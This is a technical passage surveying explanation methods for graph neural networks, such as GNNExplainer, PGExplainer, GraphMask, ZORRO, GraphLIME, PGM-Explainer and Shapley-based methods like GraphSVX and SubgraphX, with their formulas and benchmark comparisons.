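### Penalties, gradient descent and the threshold

Without further terms, the mask could keep every edge, because the whole graph reproduces the prediction perfectly. GNNExplainer therefore adds two penalties. In the form that He and Mishne give, the loss is

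L = −log p(c) + α · Σ ωₑ + β · average of h(ωₑ)

with h(ω) = −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω)

Here p(c) is the probability of the predicted class on the masked graph. The α term penalizes every edge kept. The β term penalizes intermediate values of ω, because h is 0 when ω is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum at 0.5.

Ying and colleagues set α to 0.005. At that price, dropping an edge pays off if it lowers the probability of the class by less than about half a percent of its value. The whole procedure runs as follows:

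1. Give each edge in the computation graph a random number Mₑ, and turn it into a strength ωₑ between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid. The strengths start at about 0.5 on average.
2. Multiply each edge's entry in the adjacency matrix by its strength, and run the trained network on the result.
3. Compute the loss, and use backpropagation to find how it would respond to a small change in each of the numbers.
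4. Move all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat from step 2, for 100 to 300 rounds in the original experiments.
5. Drop the edges whose strength is below a threshold, and keep the connected piece that contains the node in question. For graph classification, keep the largest connected piece.

Ying and colleagues pick the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of the desired size, so the user still has to choose that size. The procedure can learn a mask over node features at the same time, using the random replacement values described earlier.

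The number of rounds does not depend on the number of edges. On the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K graph, a greedy search needs about 34,000 runs of the model to choose 60 edges, while GNNExplainer needs a few hundred, each with a backward pass.

Learning a mask also works better on the triangle where greedy search fails. If the prediction requires all three edges, each has some effect when the other two are at half strength, so the gradient pushes all three mask values towards 1. With two redundant edges, however, the loss is lowest when the mask keeps only one, because keeping the other adds α to the loss without improving the prediction. Which edge the mask keeps can depend on the random start, and this may be one reason why restarts produce different masks.

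The penalty for undecided values mostly speeds up decisions already made in the first step. He and Mishne show that its average effect at the start is zero, because the strengths are centred on 0.5, where h is flat. Once a strength has moved away from 0.5, the penalty pushes it further away.

### The planted-motif experiment of 2019

Ying and colleagues built four datasets with planted motifs to test GNNExplainer. Three of them were later used to test CF-GNNExplainer. A GNN learns to classify nodes by their role in the motif. The test is based on the assumption that if the network classifies a motif node correctly, it must have used the motif's edges.

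| Dataset | Base graph | Attached motifs | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph of 300 nodes with a few highly connected hubs | 80 five-node houses | 4: top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs, with node features | houses | 8: role and community |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree with eight levels | 80 six-node cycles | 2: inside or outside a motif |
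| Tree-Grid | binary tree with eight levels | 80 grids of 3 by 3 nodes | 2: inside or outside a motif |

The networks reached at least 95% accuracy. Each explainer then scored the edges around a node, and Ying and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the motif's edges from the rest. They compared GNNExplainer with the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix and with the attention weights of a GAT. GNNExplainer outperformed them by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, the hardest of the four datasets.

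This result was useful in 2019 because it gave the field a shared test with a known answer. But the two baselines were weak. The attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, so that comparison involved two different networks. The evaluation also left out deleting one edge at a time. In a later comparison by Kasanishi and colleagues, gradients with respect to the messages did slightly better than GNNExplainer on the houses.

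For real graphs, the experiment showed only selected pictures. In question-and-answer threads on Reddit, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three users who each replied to many others, and in general discussions it highlighted tree-like patterns. In mutagenic molecules it highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Ying and colleagues count the rings as a success, but Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, count them as an error because carbon rings are also common in harmless molecules and so don't distinguish the two classes. The same picture can therefore count for or against an explainer when nobody has established what the network uses.

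### Half-present edges

In the ordinary graphs used to train a GNN, each edge is either present or absent. While optimising the mask, GNNExplainer runs the GNN on graphs whose edges have fractional strengths, such as 0.3 or 0.7. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem, in which any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input and so affect the explanation.

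Suppose a GIN receives atom types as features, and a carbon atom has two neighbours, a nitrogen and an oxygen. If the mask gives both edges a weight of 0.5, their messages add up to half a nitrogen plus half an oxygen, a sum that no atom in an intact molecule receives. If the network responds to this sum with a high probability for the predicted class, the two half-weighted edges will score well as an explanation during optimisation. The masked messages are also smaller than usual, which causes the scale drift discussed earlier.

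GNNExplainer optimises the soft mask to preserve the prediction, but thresholding then restores the surviving edges to full strength and removes the rest. It does not run the network on the resulting subgraph. A user can do so in one extra run, and if the predicted class changes, the subgraph is not a sufficient explanation.

Yuan and colleagues sort masks by how well they avoid this problem. GNNExplainer's mask is soft, because the penalty only encourages values near 0 and 1. PGExplainer and GraphMask sample values that are nearly always close to 0 or 1, which reduces the problem and still allows training by gradient descent. ZORRO and Causal Screening use discrete masks and search for them by trial and error rather than gradient descent.

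A discrete mask prevents fractional edges, but the masked graph can still be unlike the graphs the network was trained on. A three-bond fragment of a molecule can differ from them as much as thirty bonds with fractional weights do. Some later explainers therefore train their masks to keep the perturbed graph close to the training data.

### PGExplainer: one network for many explanations

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every prediction. This is slow when there are thousands of predictions to explain, and two similar molecules can get quite different explanations. PGExplainer, by Luo, Cheng and colleagues, instead trains a second, small neural network to predict the mask.

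For each edge, the small network receives the embeddings that the GNN has computed for the two nodes it joins. When the task is to classify a node, it also receives the embedding of that node, so the same edge can get different scores in different explanations. It returns one number ωᵢⱼ per edge, which can be any real number here. During training, PGExplainer turns this number into a random strength:

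strength = sigmoid( [ log ε − log(1 − ε) + ωᵢⱼ ] / τ )

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If ωᵢⱼ is 1 and ε is 0.3, the strength is 0.54 at a temperature of 1 and 0.82 at a temperature of 0.1. As τ approaches 0, the strength becomes either 0 or 1, and in this example it is 1 with a probability of 0.73. At any temperature above 0, the formula is smooth, so the gradient of the loss can pass through it. All the randomness sits in ε, which doesn't depend on the network, and this is why the technique goes by the name of the reparameterisation trick.

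The loss is much the same as GNNExplainer's, except that it compares the network's full set of class probabilities before and after masking, and sums the results over all the training graphs and several random draws for each. After training, explaining a new graph takes one pass over its edges, whereas GNNExplainer needs a pass for every round of optimization.

Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer on the planted-motif datasets, BA-2Motifs, and the larger of the two MUTAG collections. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. PGExplainer beat the best of the other methods by up to 13.0% in node classification and 24.7% in graph classification. It was also up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting its training time, which could cancel the saving if only a few predictions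 need explaining.

Sharing one network also has drawbacks. PGExplainer scores only edges, and it needs the GNN's embeddings, whereas deleting edges requires only the GNN's output. Because the small network learns what usually matters, it might miss an unusual reason behind a single odd prediction, and odd predictions are often the ones that most need explaining.

### GraphMask: a stand-in message in each layer

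GraphMask, as mentioned earlier, replaces messages with a learned vector, here called b, instead of deleting edges. In layer k, the message that node v receives from node u becomes

z · m + (1 − z) · b

where m is the original message and z is 1 if the message stays and 0 if it goes. Each layer has its own z for every edge and its own b. An explanation can therefore show that an edge matters in the first layer but not in the third, which a single mask on the input graph can't express.

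In GraphMask, as in PGExplainer, a small trained network predicts z. It receives only the two nodes' current vectors and the message, all of which exist before the GNN makes its prediction. Training minimises the number of messages kept while holding the output within a set tolerance of the original. GraphMask samples z from a distribution that gives exact zeros a positive probability, so many messages are removed completely.

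The sharing and the lack of access to later layers are both meant to prevent the hindsight bias described earlier, in which a search keeps one edge out of ten because one is enough. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* tests this with star-shaped graphs. A central node has 6 to 12 neighbours, each joined to it by a coloured edge, and a one-layer GNN has to tell whether colour x occurs more often than colour y. The trained network never makes a mistake, so it must count every edge of colours x and y, and those edges are the correct explanation.

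| Method | Share of chosen edges that are correct | Share of correct edges found |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, separate mask for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, shared network | 98.8% | 100% |

GNNExplainer does almost exactly as badly as the exhaustive search for a smallest set. If colour x is the more common of the two colours in the question, a single edge of that colour is enough to get the right answer. Otherwise, no edges are needed. The optimisation therefore works as intended, but a smallest sufficient set is a poor description of a network that counts. The two versions of GraphMask differ only in whether the graphs share a network, which is good evidence that sharing makes the difference. However, the task is tiny and suits a method that learns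 one rule for all inputs, such as "keep the two colours in the question".

The same problem appeared in a real system, a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of people and places across documents. GraphMask removed 73% of the messages while lowering accuracy by only 0.4%, and about half of the messages it kept were in the bottom layer. With a separate mask for each example, only 0.4% of the kept messages were in the bottom layer and 91% in the top. GNNExplainer also assigned the bottom layer only 4.3% of its total score. But removing the bottom layer's messages cut accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, so the masks fitted to single examples ranked the layers' importance incorrectly.

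The learned vector b makes a removed edge harder to interpret. Training adjusts b to preserve the predictions, so b may come to resemble a typical message. An edge that carries a typical message would then count as unneeded, even if the predictions depend on receiving a similar message. GraphMask tests whether an edge's particular message matters, which is narrower than testing whether the edge matters.

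### ZORRO: discrete masks and random filling

ZORRO, from Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *Zorro*, selects nodes and features instead of edges. An entry in the feature table counts as kept only if both its node and its feature are selected. All other entries receive random values from the data, as in GNNExplainer's feature mask. The score of a selection S is the share of random fillings for which the network still predicts the original class:

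F(S) = P( class with S kept and the rest random = original class )

Funke and colleagues use random values because a fixed baseline can make a worthless explanation look good. Suppose a network sums one feature over four nodes and predicts class 1 if the sum is at least 0. If the baseline is zero, an explanation that selects nothing gives a sum of 0, so the network still predicts class 1. With random values, many of the sums are negative and the prediction changes.

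ZORRO builds its selection step by step:

1. Score every node with all features kept, and every feature with all nodes kept. Start from the best one.
2. Take the ten most promising remaining nodes and the ten most promising remaining features. Try adding each to the selection, and keep the addition with the highest F.
3. Repeat until F reaches a threshold, such as 0.85 or 0.98. Each estimate of F uses 100 random fillings.

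This search is greedy, so it can go wrong when several parts matter only together. However, ZORRO can handle redundancy by setting aside the parts chosen for one explanation and searching again among the rest. Two sufficient groups of nodes would then appear as two separate explanations.

The next table compares ZORRO with other explainers. The F columns use 300 nodes from Cora. The other columns use the houses in BA-Community, where precision is the share of selected nodes that belong to the right house. The "untrained" column repeats that test on a GCN after the first round of training, when its weights were still essentially random.

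| Method | F, GCN | F, GIN | Precision, trained | Precision, untrained | Seconds per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| PGExplainer | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 31.6 |
| Gradients | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ZORRO, threshold 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 7.1 |
| ZORRO, threshold 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 15.3 |

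ZORRO's lead in the F columns is weak evidence for the method, since ZORRO keeps adding parts until F is high enough. Its precision on the houses is better evidence, because the search uses no information about houses. Further support comes from a separate test on Cora, in which Funke and colleagues trained a new GCN on only the ten features ZORRO selected most often. This GCN reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 when using all 1,433 features.

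A method can score high precision on this planted-motif dataset without revealing anything about what a network has learned. Gradients scored 0.94 on a network that had learned practically nothing. Picking nodes close to the one being explained may be enough, since most of them belong to the same house. ZORRO scored 0 on the untrained network, possibly because such a network predicts the same class whatever the features are, so ZORRO's search stops almost at once.

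PGExplainer's low precision is also hard to reconcile with the results of Luo, Cheng and colleagues, who found it the best method on the same dataset. The difference may be partly because Funke and colleagues had to convert edge scores into node scores by splitting each edge's score between its two ends. Even so, a difference this large suggests that results for learned masks depend heavily on the set-up.

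ZORRO doesn't perturb the edges, so it can't explain a prediction that depends only on structure. If all nodes have identical features, every random filling reproduces the original input, and F is 1 for any selection.

### When a learned mask is just the sign of a gradient

He and Mishne asked whether GNNExplainer's hundreds of rounds reveal anything that edge gradients, which take much less computation, would not. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the edge's strength changes, measured at full strength. A single backward pass gives the gradients of all the edges.

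In the simplest case, a one-layer linear GNN adds up its neighbours' contributions and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero. Suppose four neighbours contribute 3, 0.5, −2 and 0:

| Contribution | Edge gradient | Effect of deleting the edge | GNNExplainer's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the probability of the positive class keeps every edge that raises the sum and drops every edge that lowers it. The size penalty also removes the irrelevant edge. He and Mishne prove that, in this case, maximising the mutual information selects exactly the edges with a positive gradient. The mask therefore does not show that one edge contributes six times as much as another, and it gives edges that lower the sum the same score as the irrelevant edge.

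For deeper networks, they prove a weaker statement about one edge at a time. The best strength for an edge is 1 if its gradient is positive at every strength from 0 to 1, and 0 if its gradient is negative throughout. The proof ignores the penalties and holds the other edges fixed, so it doesn't cover edges that depend on one another.

In one task, a one-layer linear GNN had to decide whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks nearly matched those from a rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional to each other, was 0.998. Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target recovered the evidence against the prediction. The difference between the two masks, which took two long optimisations to compute, had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients,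 which take one backward pass.

In a harder task, where a four-layer network predicted how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one, the similarity was 0.85. This is less impressive than it looks, because two masks without negative values overlap somewhat even by chance. Over many edges, a mask of random strengths has a similarity of about 0.87 with a mask that keeps every edge, and about 0.61 with one that keeps half of them. The result for the simple network is convincing, but masks with a similarity of 0.85 can still differ meaningfully.

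He and Mishne also trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real datasets, and checked how often the gradient for an edge changes sign as the edge's strength goes from 1 to 0. In node classification, the sign changed for only a small percentage of edges, so the theorem's condition usually holds. In graph classification, it changed for nearly all of them. GNNExplainer's masks often resembled the positive gradients even in graph classification, and He and Mishne suggest that the penalties push the mask towards the same choice. But the theorem can't account for this resemblance, so a user who wants to explain predictions about molecules has less reason to expect the shortcut to work.

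GraphMask gives every edge a separate strength in each layer. If the GNN is linear, its output is linear in each strength, so deleting an edge in one layer, which lowers its strength there from 1 to 0, changes the output by exactly the size of the gradient with respect to that strength. One backward pass can therefore replace hundreds of runs that each delete one edge in one layer.

The gradient and the effect of deletion no longer agree when an edge has one strength for all layers. If a message travels from v to u and back, and both directions share the strength ω, its contribution is multiplied by ω². At full strength (ω = 1), the gradient of ω² is 2, but deleting the edge changes ω² only from 1 to 0, so the gradient is twice the effect of deletion.

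The result also fails for non-linear functions. He and Mishne extend part of it to ReLU networks by assuming that each unit is active at random, independently and with the same probability, which is unlikely in a trained network. Layer-by-layer gradients and deletions were still very similar in their experiments on the infection task, which used ReLU.

With a shallow node classifier, it makes sense to calculate the edge gradients before running GNNExplainer. They take almost no compute and show both the size and the direction of each edge's effect. A learned mask is more useful where the effects of edges depend on each other, as in the triangle. Summing the gradients there overstates the total effect, just as summing the effects of single deletions does, while the mask correctly shows that the prediction requires all three edges.

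## LIME and Shapley values on graphs

If a prediction needs all three edges of a triangle, a learned mask keeps all three but doesn't divide the credit between them. If either of two edges is enough, the mask tends to keep one and drop the other. LIME and SHAP instead give every part a share of the credit. As on images, they hide parts in many combinations and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that surrogate methods need only inputs and outputs, so they also work when a network's weights and gradients are unavailable.

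### LIME's ingredients on a graph

LIME needs parts that it can switch on and off, random combinations of those parts, a measure of how far each combination is from the original, and a model simple enough to interpret. The parts are easy to define on a graph, since a list of ones and zeros can record which edges, nodes or features are on.

The random combinations cause more trouble because they can break up the structure the network detects. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a molecule contains a certain ring of six bonds, and 0 otherwise. If each sample keeps each bond with probability 1/2, the ring survives in (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, of the samples on average. With 100 samples, there is a 21% chance that none contains the ring. The output is then 0 for every sample, so every coefficient is also 0.

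Keeping more edges helps with rings but makes redundancy harder to detect. If each edge is kept with probability 0.9, a six-edge ring survives in 53% of samples. But if either of two edges is enough for a prediction, their effect is visible only when both are missing, which happens in 1 sample in 100. LIME's distance weights create the same trade-off. If distance is the number of missing edges, nearly intact graphs count for more, as they do when the probability is high.

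The linear model gives each bond in the ring only a small coefficient. Without distance weights, and with each edge kept with probability one half, an edge's coefficient approaches the average output with the edge minus the average output without it. For a bond in the ring, this is 1/32 − 0, or about 0.03. The six coefficients sum to only 0.19, although the ring accounts for the entire output. If another edge added 0.05 to the output on its own, it would rank above every bond in the ring.

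### GraphLIME and the features of neighbours

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) avoids these problems by leaving the graph unaltered. To explain the predicted class of a node v, it collects the features of every node within a few steps of v, along with the network's prediction for each, and identifies which features are associated with which predictions.

The surrogate is a method called HSIC Lasso, which compares nodes in pairs. For each feature k, it builds a table K⁽ᵏ⁾ with one entry per pair of nodes. The entry is near 1 if the two nodes have similar values of the feature and near 0 if the values are far apart:

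K⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ = exp( −(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

Another table, L, does the same for the predictions. After centring and rescaling the tables, the method looks for non-negative weights β that minimise

½ ‖ L − Σₖ βₖ K⁽ᵏ⁾ ‖² + ρ Σₖ βₖ

A feature gets a large weight if nodes that are alike in this feature also get similar predictions. The ρ term penalizes every weight, so most of them become zero. If two features carry the same information, usually only one keeps a nonzero weight. Unlike a linear model, this comparison of similarities can detect a feature whose high and low values both lead to one class while intermediate values lead to another.

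GraphLIME uses only real inputs, so there is no baseline to choose and no distribution shift. But it measures how features are associated with predictions, not how they affect them. A word that is common in papers on one subject can get a large weight even if the network ignores it. A feature that all the neighbours share gets no weight, however much the prediction depends on it. The weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature supports or opposes the class. There may also be very little data, because the average paper in Cora has 1,433 features but only four direct neighbours.

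GraphLIME does not explain edges and uses them only to decide which nodes to include. Huang and colleagues leave explaining graph structure to future work. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) extends the approach to nodes. According to *QGraphLIME* (2025), this extension applies HSIC Lasso to perturbed graphs and their outputs, and can select nodes or edges singly or in connected groups. Perturbing the graphs, however, reintroduces the sampling problem.

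Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME by labelling a random 30% of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, and simulated users had to identify such predictions from ten-feature explanations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages. PubMed is a citation network of medical papers.

| Explainer | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GraphSAGE | PubMed, GAT |
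|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| Random features | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

The advantage over LIME is fairly convincing, because the simulated users tested both methods in the same way. They removed the untrustworthy features from the explanation and checked whether a linear approximation changed its prediction. But for GNNExplainer and random features, they rejected a prediction if the explanation contained even one untrustworthy feature. Ten random features include at least one untrustworthy feature in 97% of cases, so this rule rejects almost every prediction unless the explainer avoids such features.

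Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, prove an upper bound on how much a network's output can change when the network receives only the features that GraphLIME selected. The bound is proportional to the size of the node's discarded feature values. But it holds for any selection, including a random one, so it doesn't show that HSIC Lasso, GraphLIME's selection method, chooses features well.

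### RelEx: a second GNN as the surrogate

*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) also uses perturbed graphs but changes how to sample them and what to fit. The method builds each sample outwards from the node it is explaining, including each edge it reaches with a fixed probability and then continuing from the new nodes. Every sample is therefore connected, and nearby nodes appear more often than distant ones, which replaces LIME's distance weights.

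This avoids LIME's unnecessary runs on fragments with no path to the node, but it does little for rings. If each edge is drawn once and kept with probability one half, all six edges of a ring still survive in at most 1 in 64 samples.

The surrogate is a small GCN trained to imitate the original network on these samples. A GCN can represent joint effects that a linear model misses, but its weights can't be read as an explanation. RelEx therefore learns a mask on the surrogate, much as GNNExplainer does on the original network. One version uses a soft mask and the other uses values close to 0 or 1. The explanation can be wrong if the GCN imitates the original network badly or the mask explains the GCN badly.

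The accuracy results are modest. On trees with attached grids, the near-discrete version reached an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for GNNExplainer, 0.44 for gradients and 0.50 for random scores. The method is more useful for models without gradients. Zhang and colleagues also explained a model built from logical rules, on which GNNExplainer can't run, and the soft version reached 0.71.

RelEx can also look for several explanations of one prediction by rewarding each new mask for differing from the earlier ones. This is a sensible way to handle redundancy, since a second mask could include the edge that the first left out. For an atom that belonged to both a five-atom and a six-atom ring, the first mask included only the five-atom ring, and the second included both.

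### PGM-Explainer: a Bayesian network as the surrogate

PGM-Explainer leaves all the edges in place and hides the features of random nodes. As Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Choose random nodes, set their features to the average over all nodes, and run the network. Record which nodes were changed and whether the prediction moved significantly. Vu and Thai used between 400 and 4,000 samples.
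2. Test each node for statistical dependence on the prediction, and drop those that seem unrelated.
3. Fit a Bayesian network to the rest. This is a diagram of arrows between variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable given those that point to it.

The search changes the diagram step by step to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The resulting diagram can show that one node matters only if another is present. In one example, the diagram gives a node a 47.2% chance of having its predicted role when nothing is known about its surroundings, and 65.8% when the state of one neighbour is known.

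The screening in step 2 can miss two nodes that jointly affect the prediction. If the prediction changes when exactly one of them is hidden, but not when both or neither are, each node looks irrelevant on its own when it is hidden in half the samples. Vu and Thai prove that their selection includes every node it needs, but the proof assumes that the data contain no such cases.

Vu and Thai built one dataset in which a node's role depends on several neighbours together. PGM-Explainer found 95% of the correct nodes in this dataset, compared with 74% for their version of SHAP and 61% for GNNExplainer. On a network of Bitcoin traders who rate each other, 87% of the accounts that PGM-Explainer ranked in its top three had rated the target positively, compared with 54% for SHAP and 38% for GNNExplainer. The Bitcoin result is weaker evidence because this way of scoring explanations assumes that the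 GNN relies on positive ratings.

The results on house-shaped patterns leave it unclear which perturbation PGM-Explainer used. In Duval and Malliaros's version of BA-Shapes, all nodes have identical features, so replacing a node's features with the average changes nothing. If Vu and Thai's data have the same property, PGM-Explainer must have used a different perturbation or had no signal to work with. Vu and Thai say they implemented other perturbations, but describe the average as the one used in the paper.

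### The Shapley formula, applied to edges

A Shapley value averages an edge's contribution over all the orders in which the edges could join the graph. Many of these orders put the same edges before e, so it is easier to sum over coalitions. For n edges, the value of edge e is

φₑ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S + e) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of edges without e, |S| is the number of edges in S, and f is the network's output on a coalition. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the edges in S come before e.

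When either of two edges is enough, an edge contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Each edge comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. In the triangle, an edge contributes 1 only if the other two are already there. Each edge comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

When the output is a sum of products, as in the earlier expressions a + b − ab and abc, dividing each term's coefficient evenly among its edges gives the Shapley values directly. In a + b − ab, edge a gets 1 from the term a and −1/2 from the term −ab, for a total of 1/2. The same calculation gives the Shapley values for rings, shown here with LIME coefficients for samples that keep half the edges.

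| The output is 1 if the graph contains | Deleting one edge | LIME | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two edges | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A whole triangle | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A whole six-edge ring | 1 | 1/32 | 1/6 |
| Either of two six-edge rings | 0 | about 1/32 | 1/12 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 1 in every row. They also solve the earlier problem of a molecule with two benzene rings.

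Shapley values are easier to estimate for rings as well. When bonds are added in a random order, each bond of a six-bond ring has a 1 in 6 chance of being the one that completes it. When LIME keeps or removes each bond by a coin flip, the other five bonds are all present in only 1 sample in 32.

### Too many coalitions, broken graphs and the choice of players

A molecule with 31 bonds has about 2.1 billion coalitions, so calculating Shapley values exactly is usually impractical. The simplest way to estimate them is to add the bonds one at a time in a random order and record how much each one changes the model's output. For this molecule, one order takes 32 model runs and gives one contribution for every bond. After averaging over 100 orders, or 3,200 runs, a typical estimate for a bond in the ring would be 0.17 with a standard error of 0.04. That is precise enough to pick out the ring, but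 not to rank bonds with similar scores.

Many coalitions also form disconnected subgraphs. If w is three steps from v and can reach it only through two other nodes, w can contribute to v's prediction only when both are present. The Shapley value then splits the credit for w's information among all three nodes. This is reasonable for identifying which nodes the prediction needs, but misleading for identifying where the information comes from.

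The scores also depend on what counts as a player, the game-theory term for a part that can join a coalition. Suppose either of two pieces of evidence is enough for a prediction for node v. One belongs to a direct neighbour u, and the other belongs to a node w, which is connected to v through a middle node m.

| Players | Credit for u's route | Credit for w's route |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, which the experimenter deletes | u–v: 2/3 | w–m: 1/6, m–v: 1/6 |
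| Nodes, whose features the experimenter hides | u: 1/2 | w: 1/2, m: 0 |

The split of credit depends on whether edges or nodes are the players, and neither answer is wrong. When edges are the players, w's route gets less credit because it needs two edges. Both sources get equal credit when nodes are the players, because m's edges are always there to pass the message on.

### GraphSVX: nodes and features in one regression

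GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, adapts Kernel SHAP to node classification. Its players are the nodes around v and v's own features. It isolates each missing node and sets each missing feature to its average, then fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the scores. A coalition of s players out of M has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ M · s · C(M − 1, s) ]

where C(M − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s players from M − 1. With 31 players, all the coalitions of one player together count eight times as much as all those of 15. The same goes for coalitions that leave out only one player. Such nearly complete coalitions are exactly what LIME's coin flips rarely produce, and they keep a structure of six players intact in 25 cases out of 31.

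There are far too many coalitions to test them all, so GraphSVX takes several shortcuts. It ignores nodes too far away to affect the prediction and features whose values are close to average. It samples the smallest and largest coalitions first, then moves on to medium-sized ones until it reaches its sampling limit. It also tests features and nodes separately, so ten features and 20 nodes have about one million combinations to sample from instead of one billion.

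Testing node features and neighbouring nodes separately can change their scores. GraphSVX tests node v's features with all the other nodes isolated, and tests the other nodes with all of v's features present. Suppose the output is 1 if v has both a certain feature and a certain neighbour, and 0 otherwise. Adding the feature never changes the output because the neighbour is isolated, so the feature scores 0. Adding the neighbour always changes the output from 0 to 1 because the feature is present, so the neighbour scores 1. Ordinary Shapley values would give each 1/2. Duval and Malliaros treat this division of the score between features and nodes as an extra axiom, which they call relative efficiency.

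On the planted-motif datasets, GraphSVX used 400 to 1,500 samples and took 2 to 8 seconds per node, about as long as GNNExplainer. Duval and Malliaros report that it beat GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer on five of six tasks. The exception was mutagenic molecules, where they had expected PGExplainer to do better because the known answer favours methods that score edges. Reconnecting distant nodes through a shortest path raised accuracy on the two tree datasets by an average of 19%, but made no difference on BA-Shapes and BA-Community, where most of the correct nodes are direct neighbours.

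The most revealing result is a comparison of sampling schemes. The table gives the share of correct nodes found.

| Sampling | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSVX's scheme | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Random coalitions | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Nearly all coalitions | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

GraphSVX finds the planted patterns less reliably when it tests nearly every coalition than when it tests a small, selective sample, even though testing nearly all of them should give the most exact Shapley values. On Tree-Cycles, accuracy rose from 0.83 with 500 samples to 0.95 with 1,500, then fell to 0.88 with 3,000. GraphSVX's good results therefore seem to depend a lot on prioritizing very small and very large coalitions, and not only on the theory of Shapley values. Either the exact values don't match the planted patterns, or the mid-sized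 coalitions are so unlike the training graph that the network's outputs on them are mostly noise.

### SubgraphX: scoring whole subgraphs

Adding up the scores of single nodes doesn't show how important they are as a group. The SubgraphX method from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats a connected subgraph as one player and each node outside it as a separate player. The subgraph's Shapley value is its average contribution when it joins coalitions of those other nodes. To save time, SubgraphX samples the coalitions at random and includes only nodes within L steps of the subgraph, where L is the number of GNN layers.

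There are far too many connected subgraphs to score them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go:

1. Start with the whole graph and consider every way to prune it that leaves a connected subgraph.
2. Score each resulting subgraph, and move to the one with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average score that earlier searches obtained after this choice. U is larger for subgraphs that score well themselves but that the search has rarely visited.
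3. Keep pruning until the subgraph is small enough, then use its score to update Q for every choice along the way.
4. Return to the whole graph and repeat. At the end, report the small subgraph with the highest score.

The search takes a lot of computation. Reducing a 30-atom molecule to five atoms, one atom at a time, can mean scoring 30 + 29 + … + 6 = 450 subgraphs on the first pass. If each score uses 100 sampled coalitions and each coalition takes two model runs, the total is 90,000 runs. Requiring subgraphs to stay connected rules out some of them, and later passes can reuse earlier scores.

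A ring that fully determines the prediction gets a score of 1 when it is treated as a single player. But so does any larger subgraph that contains the ring and some irrelevant atoms, so the user has to choose a sensible maximum size. Grouping also changes how redundant parts share credit. Suppose either of two six-atom rings is enough for the prediction. If every atom is a separate player, each gets 1/12, so each ring gets 1/2 in total. If one ring is grouped into a single player and the other ring's atoms stay separate, the grouped ring gets 6/7. The search would then report that ring as almost fully responsible, although the network would have made the same prediction without it.

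### GStarX: a value that depends on the edges

The Shapley formula does not account for which nodes are neighbours. GStarX replaces it with the Hamiache–Navarro value, a rule from game theory for players who can cooperate only through links. The rule adds to each connected coalition's value a share of the extra output from joining it with each neighbouring node. This step is repeated until the values converge, and the final value of each single node is its score.

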